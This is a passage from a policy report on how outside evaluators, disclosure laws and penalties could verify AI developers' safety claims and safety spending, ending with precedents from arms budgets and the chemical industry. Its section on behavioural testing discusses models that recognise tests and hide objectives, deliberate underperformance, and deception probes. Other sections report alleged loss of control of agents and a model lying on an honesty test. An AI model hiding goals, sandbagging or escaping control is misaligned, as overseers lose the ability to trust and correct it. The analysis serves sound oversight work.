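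METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also share its broadest conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other significant gaps where they occurred in the text, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. Another team might have reached a different figure from the same files, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

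A compute audit could copy this arrangement. The auditor would publish the safety share, say which records the company had withheld from the public, and explain how much the conclusion depended on them.

### A true statement that misled

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what the company knew. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

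METR found from the figures in the private report that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and so found that the report understated the acceleration, although the public sentence was literally true by that indicator. An auditor who checked only whether the number was below two would have approved the sentence. Auditors of safety spending would face the same problem if a company chose the most flattering of several honest definitions, so they need to judge whether a statement leaves readers with the right impression.

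In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and it did not conclude that Anthropic had hidden a serious danger. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

### Evaluators inside the company

While METR was working, Anthropic promised to make this kind of access permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods produced well-behaved AI, rather than examining only the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did,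 and asked governments to require it of other developers.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outside auditors should work inside a company rather than see only the final version of a model. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm. Models may also recognise a test. Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

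Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic invites its evaluators, while bank supervisors represent a regulator and the bank cannot simply dismiss them.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access by mid-October. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators could eventually examine safety investment, since Anthropic wants them to monitor how it splits its compute, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

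*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under an older agreement. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, but readers of reviews published on such terms cannot be sure that the company didn't block a harsher one. METR now has the right to disclose redactions, which partly fixes this problem.

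OpenAI was the next to act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
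| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably the monitoring system as well | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A six-week pilot on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

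NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but reached the same conclusion. OpenAI gives each assessor what it thinks the study needs, such as checkpoints, source code or training data. An assessor with this kind of access may have to ask before following a suspicion into a neighbouring project, which an employee can do without asking.

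The publication rules for Apollo Research's work with OpenAI are more detailed than METR's summary of its terms with Anthropic. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to describe the evaluator's own limits an essential part of the pilot.

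A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI told Apollo Research that a model had gone into use before its safety tests. Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or independent evidence established it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and mistakes, but it also makes interviews less useful for discovering what the records leave out.

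The pilots were too new in early December to show how well the rules work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* dates from 13 November, so even its six-week study could not have finished by then. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on how models behave and how well safeguards catch them, not on the company's spending.

Other developers have made a weaker promise. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring someone to test a finished model, without letting anyone read its internal records.

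### Can a company choose its own examiners?

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the organisations that assess them and decided what each could see. An evaluator that wants access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it, because it has little to study without that access. A company could also choose evaluators who focus on areas where it expects to do well.

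METR's record is the best answer so far. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the evidence was inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, but still published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended reading the original.

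The November findings were also awkward for Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the findings appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and less than two months after its chief executive urged the industry to slow down. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates.

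These cases show that an evaluator chosen by a company can publicly criticise that company's reasoning. They are weaker evidence that such an evaluator would contradict a commercially important conclusion, because METR agreed both times that the risk was low. In May, it based that agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. The company also volunteered for scrutiny, and a developer with more to hide might never invite METR.

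Cotra replies that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge which evaluators are competent and tough, and a company would gain little from hiring a friendly one. But companies control much of the evidence. When Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, it also removed most of what an outsider would need to judge METR.

Using several evaluators helps if they are independent of the company and can examine the same question. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work there looks a lot like contract work, but he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. OpenAI's assessors also each examine a different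 subject, so if one wrote a lenient report, the others' reports might not contradict it.

A stronger remedy would take the choice away from the company: an accreditation body could assign auditors, or a law could require audits on standard terms. That would also make results easier to compare, since a developer could not negotiate a narrower study than its rival accepted. The shortage of qualified people may be a more immediate limit. METR alone was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, and its main study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks to answer essentially one question.

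### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Even a competent and independent auditor cannot confirm some safety claims by testing models. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not begin to escape human control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Developers mostly respond with tests of the model's behaviour, but a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that has no hidden objective.

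How much an auditor learns when a model passes a test depends on whether the model can recognise tests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would recognise every test and behave well, it is as likely to pass as a model without one, so the auditor's estimate should still be 10 percent after a thousand passes.

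Now suppose the model recognises only nine tests in ten and misbehaves in half of the others. It would pass a single test 95 percent of the time, but would pass 100 independent tests in a row only 0.6 percent of the time. A hundred passes should then reduce the auditor's estimate from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right about a model that hides perfectly, but tests can still provide good evidence about one that sometimes slips. However, the auditor seldom knows which kind of model it is testing, and the model may recognise a hundred similar tests by the same clue.

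Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They think tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or the presence of a particular ability. Writing a working cyberattack shows that a model has that ability, but a model that fails to write one may be incapable, badly prompted or deliberately underperforming.

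Evidence from inside the model could help. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to verify on their own that a model has no hidden objectives.

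Probes also require access to the model's internal numbers, which independent evaluators did not routinely have under the 2024 and 2025 agreements that Seth and Sankarapu examined. Embedded evaluation has since widened that access a little, at least at OpenAI, where Goodfire's researchers will study models' internals during training.

The argument leaves most claims about spending and procedures standing, because the evidence for them consists of records and not of the model's behaviour:

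| Claim | Main evidence | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We used 6 percent of our research compute for safety." | Job logs, chip counts and project records | True or false, within a margin of error |
| "We test every model before using it internally." | Usage records and dated test results | True or false, if the usage records are complete |
| "Our review board can stop a launch." | Company rules, minutes and past decisions | The board has the power, and has or hasn't used it |
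| "This model can find flaws in software." | Tests | True, if it succeeds |
| "This model cannot help a novice make a pathogen." | Tests, including attempts to bring out hidden ability | Testers failed to get such help from it |
| "This model has no hidden objectives." | Tests and evidence from inside the model | Nobody has found one |

A company could also falsify its records by altering a date or leaving a model off the list. But a forged test report leaves traces that an auditor can look for in backups, emails and interviews with colleagues. Sealed hardware could make forgery harder by tying a test score to a particular model. Because these safeguards would not improve a bad test, an auditor who confirms that the developer tested all 40 of its models should also report how hard the testers tried and whether the models showed signs of recognising the tests.

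## Disclosure laws and penalties for false reports

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give outside evaluators access, but a careless developer can decline. A law can require disclosure from willing and unwilling developers alike. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers describe how they manage their models' most serious risks. None of these laws requires a developer to disclose how much money, staff or compute it devotes to safety.

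### What a law adds to a voluntary report

Under a voluntary system, a developer with a low safety share can stay silent or say that it never calculated the figure. A legal duty to publish the figure removes both options, and a common format prevents each company from choosing the most flattering definition. If the law also gives an official the right to check the figure, that official can demand the job logs instead of asking for them. A penalty for false reports discourages companies from lying.

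A law also has to settle who receives which information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers tell only the government about their training runs, including the compute they use. Developers would share information about risks and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers that also report. A compute report could follow the same division, with only officials seeing the total chip-hours. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, since a new method for controlling a model can be both a safeguard and a capability.

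### What the three laws require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed or used in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
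| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Mainly a summary of the training data |
| What officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a statement of ownership | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| Who may check | Nobody has a right to inspect; the Attorney General can investigate and sue | A new state office reviews reports and makes rules; the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
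| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No known case | None, because the law starts in January 2027 | No known fine |
| Safety spending figure | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is roughly 70 million hours of work on H100 chips at typical efficiency.

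SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer assesses such risks, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages models that only its own staff can use.

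The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This could cover a safety share that a company publishes voluntarily. If a developer claimed to use 10 percent of its research compute to prevent catastrophes and the true share was 4 percent, the Attorney General could argue that the claim misrepresents how the company manages catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. A developer that had counted human-feedback training as safety research might be able to rely on that exemption.

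New York's law copies most of SB 53. Its main addition is an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the office has broad power to make rules, which the agency overseeing SB 53 lacks. These rules could include further reporting or publication requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York might therefore be able to require a compute split without passing another law, although a developer could challenge such a rule in court.

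The EU's extra duties apply to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the Commission their safety frameworks and a report on each model.

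The code comes closest to regulating safety investment. Under it, developers should give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it sets no amount and does not require them to publish a total. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company for answering a request with misleading information. An official who doubted that a safety team had enough compute could therefore ask for the records.

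Legislators in California and New York considered stronger rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not. The California Legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) reports that New York's original bill had higher fines and would have banned models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury.

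CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That may help explain why no law requires developers to disclose a safety share, since Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

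### Publishing a framework and following it

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, explains that the state trusts companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about their own systems. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say, but SB 53 gives officials no routine way to do this. The report concludes that California will need a stronger system for evaluating developers and must make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

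For example, the invented developer that used four of its 40 models without testing them could publish its framework and send the state its summaries on time, and neither would have to reveal the missing tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law produces statements of intent instead of verified compliance.

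Whistleblowers may be the state's best source of evidence that a report is false, but SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections. An engineer who maintains the job logs might be the only person to notice that 20 million rented chip-hours are missing from a report, but would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a violation, but an engineer who didn't know about that law might not come forward.

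Officials will also hear about only some incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this substantially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Most of the incidents probably hurt nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report them.

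Even a complete report is useful only if someone can interpret it. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither state's law specifies how officials should analyse what they receive, and they question whether the states have the capacity to enforce the laws.

California has started to address the shortage of auditors with laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A newer bill, the Assure Act, would go further by placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

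### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused three developers of breaking their own frameworks. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity ability "High". The Midas Project says that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions, and that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

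In the same month, Google updated its "Deep Think" reasoning mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

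xAI's 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher's account of these replies comes from the accuser, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the three cases. With better access, an auditor could probably resolve the dispute with Google in a day by checking which model file Deep Think used. Access would help less with the OpenAI dispute, which is about what a sentence means and needs someone with the authority to interpret the framework. The xAI case predates SB 53.

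Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, while its more detailed safety policy remained voluntary. Anthropic later dropped that policy's central promise to pause, and its chief scientist said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer that promised a safety share of 10 percent in its legal framework could be fined if it managed only 8 percent, so it would do better to leave the number out.

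These laws lack a common reporting format. An independent board, rather than the companies, could supply one by defining safety compute for every developer. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues, however, that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards.

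### False statements to investors

Securities law can punish a false safety claim even where no AI law applies. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must first file a detailed description of its business. If the description contains an untrue statement of an important fact, buyers can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

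Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and its filing says that 10 percent of its research compute goes to safety. A newspaper shows that the true figure is 4 percent, and the stock falls to $45. Investors could claim up to $500 million. If the company proves that $4 of the fall came from other bad news, its liability drops to $100 million, which is still a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine.

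Securities law protects investors, not rivals or the public. If the share price did not move when a lie about safety spending came out, investors would have lost nothing and the company would owe them little. The law also generally punishes false statements more readily than silence, so a company can avoid the risk by giving no figure.

Published accounts of Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing give its total compute spending but no separate figure for safety. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool, which suggests that investors should not expect one. If a developer's filing did include the share spent on safety, its auditors would not normally check that figure unless it was part of the financial statements.

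### Deceptive claims to the public

Every US state also prohibits deceptive business practices, and several states have used these laws against OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits.

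California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General called the company's safety and security promises deceptive. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. The courts have not yet decided whether either state is right.

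According to Xinhua, the California case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its power to stop a public nuisance. News reports of the suit do not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law has a smaller fine than SB 53, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but a court may find many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. At $2,500 each, a court would have to find 40,000 violations by one defendant for the penalties to reach $100 million.

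California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena nearly seven weeks before suing the company. A state that suspects deception can therefore force a company to hand over evidence, even though it cannot routinely inspect the company. A false safety share on a developer's website might lead to a similar case, but the state would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead the public, which would be harder if only rivals and specialists read the figure.

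### When lying pays

A penalty deters a false report if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from lying. With q as the chance of detection, F as the penalty and G as the gain, the condition is

q × F > G.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 1 percent of that was almost $100 million. If a developer with the same costs said it spent this 1 percent on safety but actually spent it on capability research, it would gain about $100 million, because it would get the reputation for safety without paying for the work. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, about a hundredth of that gain.

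| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $500,000 |
| 12.5% | $800 million | $125,000 |

The state could try to count each false report as a separate violation, but with a report every two weeks, the fines for a quarter would total only about $7 million.

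Fines that grow with the size of the company deter lying better. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, those caps would be $100 million and $300 million. The larger fine would deter a lie worth $100 million if the chance of detection were more than a third. Under the EU's rule, a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which would deter the same lie if the chance of detection were about 7 percent. But the EU fine would apply only if the lie broke one of the Act's rules, for example by misleading the Commission when answering a request. Courts and regulators may also impose much less than the maximum.

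Fines are only part of what a developer risks. The amounts in this example are invented:

| Consequence if caught | Cost |
|---|---|
| SB 53 fine | $1 million |
| Surrender of the gain | $100 million |
| Damages to investors and to people the model has harmed | $100 million |
| Lost customers and recruits | $200 million |
| A 10 percent chance of losing a market worth $1 billion | $100 million |
| **Total** | **$501 million** |

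If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected cost is $100.2 million, which is just enough to deter the lie. The SB 53 fine adds almost nothing to that cost. Surrendering the gain could not deter the developer by itself unless detection were certain, because a developer caught one time in five keeps its profit the other four times. A developer with no public shareholders and no sales outside the United States might face only the first, second and fourth costs. These total $301 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 33 percent to deter it.

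Reputational loss is the largest item in the example and the hardest to estimate. Developers seem to lose little by keeping quiet about safety, but customers may react more strongly to a proven lie. The loss also depends on timing, since a company that expects to win the race within a year may not care what customers think of it in three years.

Better detection can replace higher penalties. If an audit raised the chance of catching the lie from 5 to 50 percent, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Courts may be unwilling to impose enormous fines over a disputed accounting label, which is a strong argument for giving someone the right to inspect.

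Large penalties also put honest developers at risk. If officials wrongly judged 2 percent of honest reports to be false, and each such finding cost the developer $501 million, publishing a report would cost an honest developer about $10 million on average. Where disclosure is voluntary, many would choose not to publish. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces this risk, but it also gives dishonest developers an excuse. A legislature that wanted severe penalties would need to make publication compulsory and define safety compute clearly enough that honest mistakes were rare.

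None of the three laws sets a minimum share of spending for safety. A developer that spends almost nothing on safety can avoid penalties for false reports by reporting its spending truthfully.

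## What verification achieved for arms budgets, chemical plants and nuclear power

No frontier developer has yet had to prove what it spends on safety, so evidence on how such a duty would work must come from other fields. Governments have tried to make their military budgets comparable, but this work led to no agreed cuts. American chemical companies have adopted a common safety code, and chemical plants greatly reduced their toxic emissions, but companies that had not adopted the code reduced theirs at least as fast as those that had. The owners of American nuclear plants have inspected one another since 1980, and the plants became much more reliable, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the inspections.

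### Military budgets

A proposal put to the United Nations General Assembly in 1973 would have cut the military budgets of the Security Council's five permanent members by 10 percent and used part of the savings for development aid. The cuts never happened, but the proposal started a long effort to make military budgets comparable. The United Nations (2010) recounts this effort in *Promoting Further Openness and Transparency in Military Matters*, written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Experts designed a standard form, 14 states helped to test it, and in December 1980 the General Assembly asked every government to fill it in each year.

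The form is a grid. Its columns are parts of the armed forces, such as land, naval and strategic forces. Its rows are operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development, each divided further. According to a 1982 United Nations report, the General Assembly said in 1981 that work on comparability and verification was meant to make agreements on cuts possible.

Governments define military spending differently. A soldier's pension may come from the social security ministry, and weapons research may be part of a general science budget. Some governments buy arms with revenue from natural resources that never enters the budget, and some armies run businesses and keep the proceeds. SIPRI compared the forms with other sources and found that governments left out pensions more often than anything else. If a state spends 100 units, including 15 on pensions, and reports only 85,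 it seems to have made more than the 10 percent cut even though it has not reduced its spending.

Price differences also make military budgets hard to compare. A state that pays 500,000 conscripts $1,000 a year spends $500 million on their wages, while one that pays the same number of volunteers $20,000 spends $10 billion. Inflation distorts comparisons over time. If military prices rise by 10 percent, an unchanged budget buys about 9 percent less. In 1982 a group of experts recommended measuring what each currency could buy for an army and how fast military prices rose in each state. A 1985 UN report explained how to construct such measures.

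Better accounting did not produce an agreement. Western governments wanted open and comparable figures before they negotiated cuts, and the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies rejected that condition. The United States and Britain sent in the form from 1981, but the Soviet Union first did so in 1990 and China only after 2000. Throughout the 1980s, negotiators therefore had no figures from the form for two of the five budgets that the original proposal would have cut. The UN's members adopted principles for reducing budgets in 1989 but went no further. In the 1990s they redefined the form as a way to build trust.

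Participation has always been voluntary:

| Period | Reports per year |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 23 on average |
| 1991–2000 | 32 on average |
| 2001–2009 | 74 on average |
| 2014, by September | 49 |

More states reported their military spending to the United Nations after 2000, following regional workshops and the introduction of a simpler form, but only 30 reported every year from 2001 to 2009. SIPRI found that the share of European states taking part fell from 81 percent in 2013 to 58 percent in 2014. Secrecy explains only some of the gaps. SIPRI could find reasonably reliable figures for about nine in ten of the states it followed, and some governments that did not submit the UN form gave similar data to the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. The United Nations suspects that many officials gave the form a low priority, and raises the possibility that states report to the financial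 institutions because they may benefit from doing so.

This effort is the closest precedent for comparing safety spending, but it tested disclosure more than verification. In 1982, the experts recognised that a verification system might be necessary. *Military Expenditures*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the UN now publishes the figures to encourage others to check them.

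AI developers would face similar accounting problems. A developer could leave rented chips out of its compute report, as a state can buy arms outside its budget, or label capability research as safety, as a state can put weapons research in its science budget. But measuring in chip-hours would avoid most of the problems caused by different wages and currencies, and an auditor would have to cover only a few companies. States usually leave things out to make their military budgets look small, whereas developers want their safety share to look large, so an auditor should look mainly for padding. The political difficulty would be much the same, because a common reporting form is of little use if the rival that worries everyone else won't fill it in.

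### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its main trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets, such as how much waste to eliminate. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

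King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not the owner had joined. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The members, 130 companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, owned about a third of the plants.

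King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit, given its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions.

Companies outside the association improved faster than its members. Before 1990, the two groups reduced their emissions at similar rates, after adjusting for size and other differences. From 1990, the outside companies' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while the members' were less than 2 points larger. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a review of the totals alone might have credited the code with a great success.

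Companies with high emissions for their size and branch had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a smokescreen by making careless companies look careful. They are cautious about saying that the code slowed its members' progress. Members also lagged on a second measure, improvement relative to similar plants, but that gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. It is safer to conclude that the code did not speed up the reduction of toxic emissions.

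*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that this study found joining led to more pollution, while a separate study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found it led to fewer accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, an unchecked code would work worst for AI risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

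The association later tightened its checks. It added a review by industry peers in 1996, but in 1998 only a quarter of the plants that campaigners contacted were willing and able to share information the code required them to publish. From 2005, all members had to have accredited outside auditors examine their headquarters and plants, and had to renew their certificates every three years.

Two studies compared members with other companies before and after this change. If members' accidents fell from 100 to 80 while other companies' fell from 100 to 85, the estimated effect of certification would be 5 fewer accidents. Li and colleagues studied 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found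 no significant effect on emissions. The emissions result is less settled, because Li and colleagues cite that research, apparently in an earlier version, as evidence of a larger fall in members' pollution after certification.

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002, the law also covered 75 percent of the code's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so companies outside the association had to do many of the same things. Vidovic and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

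An auditor who confirms only that an AI developer has a safety framework would do much the same job as these auditors. Finding out whether the framework worked would be harder than it was for chemicals, because AI has no equivalent of the emissions data that King and Lenox used to compare members with non-members.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

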